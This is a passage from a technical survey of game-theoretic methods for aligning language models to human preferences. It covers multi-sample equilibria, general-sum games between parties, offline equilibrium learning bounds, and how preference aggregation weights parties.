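2. **Each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.** All k + 1 responses are independent samples from π*. A user can strictly prefer at most one of them to all the others, and each player has the same chance of having written it.
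3. **No rival does better.** At equilibrium, a player cannot gain by switching policy. Any rival response therefore beats all k samples with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

In the remaining cases, the user likes at least one of the k samples as much as the rival's response. Two samples therefore succeed at least two thirds of the time, and nine samples at least 90%.

No method can guarantee a higher rate in general. Suppose there are K possible responses and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Some response is missing from the k samples with probability at least 1 − k/K, and when it is missing, at least 1/(k + 1) of users prefer it to all k samples. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/K), which approaches k/(k + 1) as K grows. Choosing responses uniformly at random would also satisfy nearly everyone eventually, but it could take about as many samples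 as there are possible responses.

The theorem covers fixed rankings and several models of noisy choice, but it means less when choices are noisy. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets, each copy of a response gets its own random boost. If A and B are equally good, two copies of A beat one copy of B two thirds of the time, so the guarantee can hold even when all the responses are identical. With fixed rankings, a second copy of A adds nothing, so only a different response can help.

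### An example with a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of users want y1, 40% want y2, and the model writes two responses. Let p be the probability that the shared policy gives y1. In the three-player game, y1 wins only if the user prefers it and both opponents wrote y2, while y2 wins only if the user prefers it and both opponents wrote y1. At equilibrium the two responses have equal payoffs:

0.6 · (1 − p)² = 0.4 · p²

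The solution is p ≈ 0.55. Either response then beats both samples about 12% of the time, so the probability that at least one sample is unbeaten is about 0.88 against either response.

The table compares this policy with alternatives. The last two columns show how often at least one of two samples is as good for the user as the rival's response.

| Policy | Probability of y1 | Success against y1 | Success against y2 |
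|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised Nash | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Regularised Nash, β = 0.1, even reference | 73% | 96% | 79% |
| Matching the population's split | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| Three-player equilibrium | 55% | 88% | 88% |
| Even split | 50% | 85% | 90% |

The three-player equilibrium has the best worst case, but an even split is almost as good when there are only two responses. The equilibrium's advantage over random choice is larger when most possible responses are bad. A substantial KL penalty keeps some variety in the regularised Nash policy, which makes the failure of repeated sampling less severe. At β = 0.003, however, the policy gives y1 practically every time.

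More variety lowers the win rate if the user sees only one response. If a tie counts as half a win, a single sample from the three-player equilibrium wins about 46% of the time against a policy that always gives y1, compared with 50% for the Nash policy.

These figures assume that a user is satisfied when the model and its rival give the same response. If a random draw breaks these ties instead, the three-player equilibrium gives y1 80% of the time, and its guaranteed success rate is exactly two thirds. The tie rule matters even when k = 1. Cai and Zheng describe that game as identical to NLHF, but with 60–40 preferences and their tie rule, its equilibrium gives y1 60% of the time. Random tie-breaking restores the usual Nash policy, which always gives y1.

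### Different numbers of responses

A developer may train for one number of samples and deploy with another. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy from the game for k samples succeeds with probability at least ℓ/(k + 1) when the model writes ℓ ≤ k responses. Writing more than k responses never lowers the guarantee for k.

The rival may also write several responses. If it can choose any set of ℓ responses, the guarantee for k samples falls to (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1). If it instead draws ℓ independent samples from a single policy, a policy trained for that case can guarantee k/(k + ℓ). With k = 4 and ℓ = 2, these guarantees are 60% and about 67%.

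### Finding the equilibrium

When k is greater than 1, no general theorem guarantees that ordinary self-play converges to an equilibrium of the (k + 1)-player game. The result for polymatrix games doesn't apply, because the payoff for beating the best of several responses is not a sum of payoffs from pairwise contests.

The game can also have equilibria that lack the guarantee. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, and two of three players always answer A while the third always answers B. This is an equilibrium because the third player would only tie by switching to A, and a tie earns nothing. Yet two samples from the third player's policy would both be B, and everyone would prefer A to either of them. Training therefore has to find an equilibrium in which all the players use the same policy. Cai and Zheng show that if self-play by gradient ascent with one shared policy reaches a point where the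 policy stops changing, that point is such an equilibrium, but they don't show that the policy must stop changing.

A stronger guarantee holds if the developer keeps every checkpoint from no-regret self-play. For each prompt, the system picks one checkpoint at random and draws all k responses from it. After about 1/ε² rounds of self-play, this mixture succeeds with probability at least k/(k + 1) − ε. Storing and serving many language models would be costly, as it is for the average policies of two-player methods.

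Their newest result avoids this problem by turning the setting into a two-player game. The model writes k responses, its rival writes one, and a random draw settles ties. Each extra sample helps less than the one before, which makes the model's payoff concave in its policy, a condition of standard two-player theory. Both sides can use the same optimal policy, so developers need to train only one. COMAL's last policy converges to a solution, provided the starting policy gives positive probability to the same responses as that solution. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and nobody has tested the method on language models.

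The (k + 1)-player game has no KL penalty, so nothing in its target keeps the policy near the responses on which a learned preference model is most accurate. Adding the usual penalty would weaken the guarantee in the same way as in the two-player game. Step 3 of the proof would limit a rival's chance of beating all k samples to

1/(k + 1) + β · [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)]

where π' is the rival's policy. A rival further from the reference than π* could therefore win more often than 1/(k + 1).

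An ordinary preference dataset may not determine the equilibrium. Consider two populations that rank three responses, a, b and y. In the first, half the users rank y first and half rank it last, and each half is evenly split on whether a or b is better. In the second, half the users rank a first, y second and b last, while the other half rank b first, y second and a last. Every pairwise preference is 50–50 in both populations. But if users are shown both a and b, everyone in the second population will prefer at least one of them to y, while only half the users in the first will.

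Anonymous pairwise labels cannot distinguish populations with the same pairwise win rates, however many labels developers collect. To tell such populations apart, developers would need either annotators who choose among at least three responses or records that link several comparisons by the same person. They do not need this information for the averaged game, because pairwise win rates determine all its payoffs.

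Even an exact equilibrium guarantees only that the set contains a suitable response, which a user or an automatic selector still has to find. Users may not want to read many answers, and a selector can choose the wrong one.

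## Can an equilibrium be learned when each party has its own preferences?

Most of the games so far use one preference function for every comparison, however many policies take part. If each party judges outcomes by its own preferences, the game is usually general-sum, and several guarantees that Nash learning relies on no longer hold.

Suppose two organisations publish a joint statement, and each has a language model write half of it in either English or French. Party 1 prefers English and party 2 prefers French, but a statement in two languages is useless to both. Each cell gives party 1's reward, then party 2's.

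| | Party 2 writes English | Party 2 writes French |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 writes English | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| Party 1 writes French | 0, 0 | 0.6, 1 |

### What a general-sum game lacks

By the minimax theorem, an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game also has the best worst-case payoff. In the joint-statement game without a KL penalty, the parties are at equilibrium if both always write English, but party 1 then gets a payoff of 0 if party 2 switches to French. Party 1 can guarantee itself at most 0.375, by writing English 37.5% of the time.

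A zero-sum game also has the same value at every equilibrium. The joint-statement game has three equilibria with different payoffs when β = 0.1 and both reference policies choose each language half the time. The rewards below exclude the KL penalty.

| Equilibrium | Party 1 writes English | Party 2 writes English | Party 1's reward | Party 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
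| Mixed | 60% | 40% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| French | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In a zero-sum game, the players can take their policies from different equilibria and still be at equilibrium. Here, if party 1 uses its policy from the English equilibrium and party 2 uses its policy from the French one, both get almost nothing.

A stronger penalty can remove the extra equilibria. At β = 1 only one remains, in which party 1 writes English 54% of the time and party 2 does so 46% of the time, so their halves match only about half the time.

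### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Computer scientists have since shown that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes PPAD as a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. "Complete" means that an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria could be used to solve every other problem in the class efficiently.

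This difficulty arises even with two players, according to *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026), although two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve. With three players, finding an exact equilibrium is complete for FIXP, a class that contains PPAD, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026). Allowing a small error does not make the problem easy in general, because finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. These results concern the hardest games, and many games, including the joint statement, are easy to solve.

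A weak KL penalty does not remove the difficulty. With a uniform reference over K responses, a regularised equilibrium is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium up to an error of β · log K. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this bound. With ten responses and β = 0.003, the error is at most 0.007. A method that efficiently found regularised equilibria at every small β would therefore also efficiently find approximate Nash equilibria. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) proves that the problem can be PPAD-hard even if only one of the two players is regularised and the other plays an exact best response.

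Self-play probably cannot avoid this obstacle either. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if a learning rule with efficiently computable steps converged to a Nash equilibrium in every game, every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm.

### GANE and the cancellation of errors

Claire Chen and Yuheng Zhang study the offline version of the problem in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (May 2026). The dataset has n records, each containing a prompt, one response from each of m parties, and a noisy reward for each party. A party's average reward lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on all parties' responses.

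Their first algorithm, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), has two steps:

1. For each party, choose the reward function that best fits the logged rewards by least squares.
2. For each prompt, find policies that form an equilibrium of the KL-regularised game with these estimated rewards. The parties act independently, so no shared signal links their responses.

The second step assumes a solver that returns an exact equilibrium. GANE therefore shows how much data learning an equilibrium requires, but leaves open how to compute one.

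The proof asks how much party i could gain in the true game by leaving the learned policies π̂. In the estimated game it could gain nothing, so the estimated value of its best response equals the estimated value of π̂. Its true gain is therefore

[true best-response value − estimated best-response value] + [estimated value of π̂ − true value of π̂]

Let z be the estimated reward minus the true reward for a joint response. The KL penalties in the second bracket cancel, which leaves the average of z when everyone follows π̂.

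The first bracket is at most minus the average of z, plus a squared term. This average assumes that party i plays its estimated best response and the others follow π̂. But party i's learned policy already is its estimated best response, and the parties act independently, so both averages cover the same joint responses. They cancel, and party i's gain is at most

(largest average error)² / (2β)

The largest average error is taken over party i's possible responses, with the others following π̂. If this error is 0.02 and β is 0.1, party i can gain at most 0.002. The squared error of a least-squares fit shrinks as 1/n, so the bound on the gain does too.

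The two-player proof in *Beyond Pessimism* also cancels errors, but it relies on one player's loss being the other's gain, whereas GANE needs only independence. GANE's guarantee limits how much each party can gain by deviating, but it does not determine which equilibrium the solver returns. In the joint-statement game, perfect reward estimates would still leave three possible equilibria.

### Coverage anchored to the reference policy

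Bounding the remaining error requires data that cover what the parties might do. Ordinary unilateral coverage requires data on every case in which one party deviates from an equilibrium, but developers have not yet found that equilibrium. GANE instead requires data on every case in which one party deviates and the others use their reference policies. Its coverage constant C is the largest ratio of a joint response's probability under such a deviation to its probability in the data.

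Because developers know the reference policies, they can collect data to meet this condition. For example, if three parties each have ten possible responses, developers can have one randomly chosen party pick its response uniformly at random in each record while the others follow their reference policies. C is then at most 30, even though there are 1,000 joint responses.

The condition is hard to meet for language models because C must be at least the number of possible responses, as with Cui and Du's original constant. The theorem does not use the more flexible measures of coverage.

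Anchoring coverage to the reference also has a price, because the learned opponents do not play their reference policies. With rewards between 0 and 1, training can multiply the probability of any response by at most exp(1/β). For m − 1 opponents, these factors multiply to exp((m − 1)/β). The theorem rounds this up to exp(m/β), and ignoring constants it gives

total gap ≤ (m/β) · exp(m/β) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n

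The symbols |G| and δ mean the same as in the two-player bound. The table gives the factor for three parties.

| β | Stated factor, exp(3/β) | Factor the proof needs, exp(2/β) | Largest change in a party's odds between two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7 | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁸ | 22,000 times |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10¹³⁰ | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 3 × 10⁴³ times |

With C = 30, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a total gap of at most 0.05 takes about 110,000 records at β = 1. This estimate uses the smaller factor and ignores the constant in the regression bound. But a penalty as strong as β = 1 leaves little to learn, because the parties' total gap could not exceed 0.375 even if they ignored the data and kept their reference policies.

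At β = 0.1, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹³ records. This is an overestimate when there are few responses, because a policy cannot raise a response's probability above 1. If each reference policy gives its ten responses equal probability, each opponent contributes a factor of at most 10, and about 15 million records are enough. This limit does not lower the estimate for long texts, because their reference probabilities are tiny.

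Methods with explicit pessimism avoid the exponential factor. Cui and Du's bound for many players shrinks only as 1/√n, but with three parties, β = 0.1 and equal coverage constants, GANE's bound would be smaller only at errors below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. GANE's faster rate therefore has no practical value as a guarantee at the weak penalties common in language-model training. GANE may still perform well, since nobody has proved that the exponential factor is necessary.

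The factor in *Beyond Pessimism* grows only as 1/β³ because the paper's proof shows that the learned policies stay close to the one true equilibrium. A general-sum game may have several equilibria, and a small error in the rewards can move the solver from one to another. GANE's proof avoids this problem by measuring errors against the learned opponents, but it then needs the exponential factor to relate those opponents to the data.

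### GAMD and correlated play

The second algorithm, General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD), does not need an equilibrium solver. It is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the parties and no party gains by committing in advance to ignore the signal.

In the joint-statement game, the parties could flip one coin and both write English on heads or French on tails. Each would earn 0.8 on average, far more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. A party that ignored the coin and always wrote its favourite language would earn only 0.5.

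GAMD starts from the reference policies. In each round, every party calculates its estimated reward for each response against the others' current policies. After t rounds, its next policy is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref,i(y) · exp(average estimated reward of y over the t rounds / β)

After T rounds, the system picks one round at random, and every party uses its policy from that round. In the estimated game, no party can gain more than 2(1 + log T)/(βT) by ignoring the chosen round. With β = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this limit is about 0.02.

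The random choice of round is a shared signal, which prevents the errors from cancelling. Suppose each party's true reward is 0.48 if the two halves match and 0.52 if they don't, but the learner estimates 0.5 in both cases. Both parties following one shared coin flip is then a coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game. In the true game, each party's reward would be 0.48, but a party that ignored the coin would get 0.50 on average.

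The possible gain of 0.02 is as large as the error in the rewards. If the parties flipped separate coins, each would earn 0.50 and neither could gain by deviating. When both parties follow the shared coin, their halves always match. A party that ignores the coin also produces mismatches, so the average error differs between the two cases.

This is why GAMD's statistical bound shrinks only as 1/√n:

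total gap ≤ m · √(exp(m/β) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n) + (m/β) · log T / T

This formula also ignores constants. The example explains the gap in the proof, but it does not show that GAMD must be slow. With those estimates and uniform reference policies, GAMD would keep both parties choosing by independent fair coin flips. The paper proves no lower bound for GAMD.

The result is also difficult to use, because the developers would have to keep policies from many rounds and make all the parties use policies from the same round each time. If each party drew its own round, their choices would no longer be coordinated.

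Some games remain hard to solve even when the equilibrium is relaxed. In a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter, no party gains by deviating even after it learns its own instruction. Such an equilibrium can be computed efficiently when the game is given as an explicit table of payoffs. But *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player's strategies form a many-sided region.

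### When the parties nearly share one objective

Some general-sum games have enough common structure to be tractable. In an α-potential game, there is a single function Φ such that whenever any one party changes its policy, the change in its own payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most α. If α is 0, the game is an exact potential game, and any policies that maximise Φ form a Nash equilibrium.

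The parties need not have identical preferences. The joint-statement game is an exact potential game with these values of Φ:

| Languages | Φ |
|---|---|
| Both halves in English, or both in French | 1 |
| Each party writes its own favourite | 0.4 |
| Each party writes the other's favourite | 0 |

If party 2 writes French and party 1 switches from English to French, party 1's reward rises from 0 to 0.6, and Φ rises by the same amount, from 0.4 to 1. Adding KL penalties preserves this structure. Each penalty depends on only one party's policy, so developers can subtract them all from Φ. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) makes the same adjustment for entropy regularisation.

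A game between competing parties can also have a potential. If two policies compete under one preference function and P(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + f(y) − f(y') for some score f, the game is an exact potential game with Φ = f(y) + f(y'). A game with a strong preference cycle, such as rock-paper-scissors, has no exact potential. In rock-paper-scissors, the players can take turns switching moves and return to where they started after four switches, each of which improves the switching player's payoff. Their gains add up to 3, but the changes in Φ must add up to zero, so α is at least 0.75.

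*Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) introduced reference-anchored coverage for such games. Its first procedure, ROPE, is the same as GANE, and its 1/n bound does not depend on α. The potential matters for computation, which the paper's second algorithm, Offline Potential Mirror Descent (OPMD), addresses.

In each round of OPMD, every party moves its log-probabilities part of the way toward its regularised best response to the others. In a potential game, these separate improvements also raise Φ. The algorithm returns the policies from one randomly chosen round, and the parties need no shared signal afterwards. The stated bound on the total gap, ignoring constants, is

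m^(3/2)/√T + m · α + (m/β) · exp((m − 1)/β) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n

Matching the 1/n rate takes about n² rounds, which is ten billion for 100,000 records. The first term also has an unstated constant factor proportional to 1 divided by the smallest probability in the reference policy, and this factor is very large for a language model. In the proof, it also multiplies part of the error from α, so the stated bias of m · α seems too small unless the game is an exact potential game.

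Chen and Zhang note that every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a constant Φ always works with α = 1, but the bias term is then at least m, which makes the bound useless. More data cannot reduce this term, so the result helps only when the parties' incentives are closely aligned.

### Separate reward models in MNPO

Wu and colleagues, who proposed MNPO, also describe a version for parties with different preferences, HT-MNPO. Player i has its own reward model r_i, which determines its own preference function P_i. Its objective is

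average over the other players j of P_i(π_i ≻ π_j) − β · KL(π_i ‖ π_ref)

As in the shared-preference version, the printed formula uses the probability of beating all the other responses as a group. The paper measures each player's possible gain separately and calls the policies nearly stationary if the largest gain is small. It states that its method has no formal convergence guarantee in this setting, because the game is general-sum.

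Each player has a single reward model, which simplifies the game. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response with a higher r_i is more likely to win against any opponent or group of opponents. Without a KL penalty, player i should always give the response with the highest r_i, whatever the others do. With a penalty, opponents affect only how strongly the player favours high-scoring responses. The objective therefore gives a player no reason to compromise with the others.

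Any compromise comes from the training loss. With a squared error, player i's loss on a pair of its own responses is

(log[π_i(y⁺) / π_i(y⁻)] − Σ_j λ_j · log[π_j(y⁺) / π_j(y⁻)] − η · [r_i(y⁺) − r_i(y⁻)])²

The sum runs over the other players. Minimising this loss pulls player i toward the other players' policies, then shifts it toward responses that its own reward model prefers. Suppose there are two players who give each other a weight λ below 1. If each round minimises the loss exactly, player 1's policy converges to

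π_1(y) ∝ exp(η · [r_1(y) + λ · r_2(y)] / (1 − λ²))

Player 1 ends up maximising a mixture of both rewards, with the other player's weighted λ times as much as its own. The reference policy disappears from the formula because its weight shrinks by a factor of λ each round. If λ is 1, both policies move toward the response with the highest total reward.

Exact training can therefore converge, but not to an equilibrium of the stated game. It behaves more like combining reward models. Wu and colleagues suggest that HT-MNPO could find an equilibrium that balances several dimensions of quality. Such a balance is plausible, but in this example it comes from the weights developers choose.

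### From joint rewards to preference labels

GANE learns from a numerical reward for each party on each joint response. An ordinary preference dataset has one label per pair of responses and does not record which party the annotator represents. Whether such labels can replace rewards depends on the game.

If two parties' models compete, preference labels fit the theory well. The joint response is the pair y_1 and y_2, one from each party's model, and an annotator from each party chooses between them. A party's reward is 1 if its annotator prefers its own model's response. Each label is a noisy observation of a preference probability, so least squares can estimate P_1 and P_2 without the Bradley-Terry assumption. Because GANE fits each party separately, the parties could label different pairs, provided each set of labels has enough coverage. But the dataset has to record which party gave each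 label.

If the models produce something together, such as the joint statement, annotators would more naturally compare two complete versions. Each label then depends on the difference between the two versions' rewards. Zhang and colleagues use this format in their offline experiments, with a Bradley-Terry model for each party. The labels determine each party's rewards only up to an additive constant, but this doesn't change the equilibria, which depend only on reward differences.

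The change of units matters more because Bradley-Terry rewards are in log-odds. If they span a range R, GANE's factor becomes exp(mR/β). R is about 4.6 if a party prefers the best outcome to the worst 99% of the time. For three parties at β = 1, the factor therefore rises from about 20 to nearly a million. GANE's proof also covers only directly observed rewards, so its 1/n rate remains unproved for comparisons of joint outcomes. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) avoids numerical rewards by defining mixed equilibria from rankings.

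In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for learning from preference labels on pairs of joint plays when an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the records. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and rewards linear in known features. Their methods remove suspicious records while fitting each party's reward, then use high and low estimates to find policies with a small gap.

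One term in their bound shrinks as 1/√n as the amount of data, n, grows. The term caused by corruption is roughly proportional to ε if the data cover every direction in the feature space, but to √ε under unilateral coverage. Ignoring other factors, altering 1% of the records adds about 0.01 to the bound in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Because finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable, Nika and colleagues also give a method for finding coarse correlated equilibria. Its bound has the same dependence on ε under unilateral coverage, and it runs in slightly more than polynomial time.

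This protects against an attacker who alters a small share of the records, but not against a party that consistently misreports its own preferences. Each record contains a label from every party, so one party that always lies corrupts every record, and the theorems require the corrupted share ε to be below one half.

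## Whose preferences does the trained policy carry?

A game between parties with different preferences gives each party its own policy, but developers usually deploy one model. They can deploy one party's policy, mix the policies, or combine the parties' preferences before training.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large parties and three responses.

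| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If each party trains alone with a weak KL penalty, party 1's policy almost always answers A and party 2's almost always answers C. Deploying either policy ignores the other party's preferences. Picking one of the two at random for each prompt gives A and C half the time each. If developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them, every pair of answers splits 50–50, so the data no longer show that B is a compromise.

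The random choice gives each party an average reward of 0.5, the same as B. The case for B therefore depends on the parties disliking the gamble, or on developers wanting a policy that doesn't randomise.

Developers can also average the policies' log-probabilities, which penalises responses that either policy makes very unlikely. Suppose party 1's policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and party 2's gives them with probabilities 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. Choosing between the policies at random gives B 39% of the time, while averaging their log-probabilities gives B 72% of the time.

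This kind of average can weight parties unequally without anyone intending it. If each policy is the exact RLHF solution for its party's reward r and penalty weight β, and all the policies share a reference, the result is the RLHF policy for the average of r/β. A party that trained with half the β of another therefore counts twice as much.

### Fixed and averaged references and challengers

Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies parties that each train their own model while observing the others' policies. They share no data. Each party v has its own preferences and its own penalty weight β_v, and divides its attention among the parties it observes, including itself. In each round it updates its policy to

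new π_v(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp(win rate of y against the challenger / β_v)

The challenger is the policy that the party's responses compete against. The reference and the challenger can each be either a fixed policy or an attention-weighted average of the observed policies. For the reference, the average is taken over log-probabilities, because several KL penalties toward different policies add up to one penalty toward that average. An averaged challenger is a random choice among the observed policies.

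Vojnović's main example has a central party and two outer ones. Each outer party gives 20% of its attention to the centre and 80% to itself. The centre gives 30% to each outer party and 40% to itself.

| | Reward of y0 | Reward of y1 | Reward of y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central party | 6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Each outer party | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the centre prefers y0 to y1 99.8% of the time, and each outer party prefers y1 to y0 73% of the time. All the parties start from an even split and have the same β. The percentages below are for β = 1.

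| Reference | Challenger | Central party's policy | Each outer party's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 99% y0 | 51% y1, 19% y0 |
| Averaged | Fixed | Approaches 100% y0 | Approaches 100% y0 |
| Fixed | Averaged | 45% y0, 27% y1 | 37% y1, 29% y0 |
| Averaged | Averaged | Approaches 100% y1 | Approaches 100% y1 |

With fixed references, the parties keep separate policies. With averaged references, they converge on one response, but which one depends on the challenger.

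### How much each party counts

When the reference is averaged and the challenger is fixed, the parties converge on the response with the highest value of

Σ_v (a_v / β_v) · r_v(y)

Here a_v is party v's long-run share of attention, the fraction of time a random walk over the parties spends at v. The walk can start at any party, and it moves to each next party with probability equal to the attention that party receives from the current one. In the example, a_v is 1/4 for the centre and 3/8 for each outer party.

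In each round, party v adds r_v/β_v to its log-probabilities, and the parties that observe it then average those log-probabilities into their own. After many rounds, this averaging weights each party's contribution by a_v. At β = 1, the centre contributes 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 in favour of y0 over y1. The outer parties together contribute 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 in favour of y1, so y0 wins.

A party's share of the influence can stay the same as the network grows. Suppose each follower gives a central model twice as much attention as that model gives to all its followers combined. The central model then has two thirds of the influence, however many followers it has.

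The reference moves with the policies, so the KL penalty no longer keeps them near their starting point. After t rounds, averaging the parties' log-probabilities, weighted by attention share, gives the RLHF policy for the weighted reward with a penalty weight of only 1/t. In the example, this policy's odds of y0 over y1 reach about 1,800 to 1 after ten rounds. If each party keeps part of its original reference in the average, the policies settle before they concentrate on one response.

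These weights apply only if influence can flow from every party to every other. If the centre is a frozen model, the outer parties end up giving y0 71% of the time and y1 26% of the time. Each outer party adds five times its own preference to the centre's log-probabilities, because it puts a weight of one fifth on the centre.

### Why intense preferences can lose their extra pull

When both the reference and the challenger are averaged, y1 wins. Even if the centre always prefers y0, it contributes only 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 above an even split in favour of y0, while the outer parties contribute 0.75 × 0.23, or about 0.17, in favour of y1.

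The limit comes from using win rates, as in the earlier comparison between Nash learning and RLHF. In the version with a fixed challenger, Vojnović's example uses raw rewards in the update. If it used win rates against a fixed challenger that gives each response equally often, y1 would win there too, with a weighted win rate of 0.54 against 0.49 for y0. This would be a weighted Borda count, whose result depends on the choice of challenger. Averaging the challenger removes that dependence and leads toward a maximal lottery.

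Whether the limit is desirable depends on what the rewards mean. If the centre's 6 reflects a serious harm that y0 avoids, and the parties' rewards are comparable, choosing y1 lowers their total reward from 6 to 2. If the centre has just used a larger scale, the limit stops the centre from gaining influence by doing so.

The general guarantee for this version is that the combined policy, averaged over all rounds, is approximately a maximal lottery for the parties' preferences weighted by a_v/β_v, though possibly no party holds such a policy in any round. MNPO's exact update is a special case with equal attention to all opponents and one shared preference function. Vojnović extends the guarantee to parties with different preferences, with an error term for how far their policies differ.

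### A test with three language models

Vojnović tested the rule for an averaged reference and fixed rewards on three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. The data came from HelpSteer2, in which people rated two responses to each prompt on several attributes. The central model's reward was the helpfulness rating, and the other two models used the complexity and verbosity ratings. In each of 25 rounds, every model averaged the observed policies to form its reference, then trained on 400 prompts.

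The two configurations gave the central model a large weight in different ways.

| Configuration | Attention shares | β | Resulting weights | Prompts that followed the weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model has a smaller β | 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25, 1, 1 | 1, 0.375, 0.375 | 94% |
| Central model gets more attention | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 93% |

The percentages cover only prompts where the weighted and unweighted sums of ratings favour different responses. There were 220 such prompts in the first configuration and 234 in the second. The combined policy initially favoured the predicted response on fewer than half of them. Vojnović also balanced the prompts so that a general preference for longer answers could not produce the result.

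The experiment shows that a smaller β and more attention can each make one model prevail, but it gives weaker evidence for the exact weights. Because the two outer models have equal weights, the weighted rule picks the central model's preferred response on every prompt in these counts, so always choosing that response would have given identical predictions. The speed at which the policies moved gives some further support, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.77 between predicted and actual speed.

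The models also changed only their relative probabilities for two given responses, and Vojnović did not measure what responses they would generate. When DPO's loss replaced the update, the combined policy followed the weighted rule no better than the unweighted rule. The experiment did not test either version with an averaged challenger.

### When every party keeps its own reference

A fixed reference with an averaged challenger is the network form of NLHF. At equilibrium, each party's policy satisfies

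π_v(y) ∝ π_ref,v(y) · exp(P_v(y ≻ observed mixture) / β_v)

P_v is party v's own preference function. An equilibrium exists for any positive penalty weights β, but the parties generally end up with different policies. They share a policy only if that policy is every party's best response to itself. Even parties with the same preferences and reference policy usually end up with different policies if their β differs.

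When there are only two responses, observing the other parties doesn't change a party's policy, because the two-response formula given earlier does not depend on the opponent. Suppose one party's annotators prefer y1 90% of the time, the other's prefer it 10% of the time, and both reference policies give the two responses equal probability. At β = 0.6, the first party's policy gives y1 66% of the time and the second's gives it 34%, however much each party observes the other.

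Vojnović proves that the equilibrium is unique if every β exceeds 1/2. If the observed policies change by a total distance d, a party's best response changes by at most d/(2β). When every β exceeds 1/2, each update therefore brings any two sets of policies closer together, so the updates converge to a single equilibrium. At β = 1, each round at least halves the distance to the equilibrium.

Such a penalty lets the policy learn little. The log-odds between two responses can change by at most 1/β, which is then below 2. The odds can therefore change by a factor of at most about 7.4, so a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time can rise to only about 7%. The language-model experiments described earlier used a β of 0.003 or less, more than 150 times smaller than the threshold.

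The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If all parties share one preference function and their attention is reciprocal, the equilibrium is unique at every β, even if their references differ. Vojnović finds a case with three equilibria when two parties have different preferences and β is small. The updates can also cycle.

Developers who want to combine these separate policies into one model still have to choose a weight for each party. For any weights, picking a party's policy at random with probability equal to that party's weight gives an approximate maximal lottery for the preferences weighted in the same way. The training process doesn't favour any particular weights.

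The guarantee is also weak where the equilibrium is known to be unique. Its error bound includes the weighted average of β_v · log(1/p_v), where p_v is the smallest probability in party v's reference policy. With at least three responses, log(1/p_v) is at least 1.1, so if every β is above 1/2, the error bound exceeds 0.5, and the mixture could lose every comparison and still satisfy the guarantee.

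### Choosing the compromise explicitly

Developers can avoid these accidental weights by choosing a rule for combining preferences before they train the policy. Zhong and colleagues estimate a separate reward for each party, then choose one policy that maximises a measure of collective welfare. They consider three measures, which can favour different responses.

| Response | Party 1's value | Party 2's value | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest value |
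|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Utilitarian welfare is the average and selects A. Nash welfare is the geometric mean and selects B. Egalitarian welfare is the lowest value and selects C. Leximin, a refinement of egalitarian welfare, breaks ties in the lowest value by comparing the second-lowest, and so on.

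Nash welfare is closely related to Nash bargaining, but neither is a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium each player has its own policy, whereas in Nash bargaining the parties share one outcome, which maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Nash welfare is the product of the parties' values themselves, without subtracting what each would get without an agreement.

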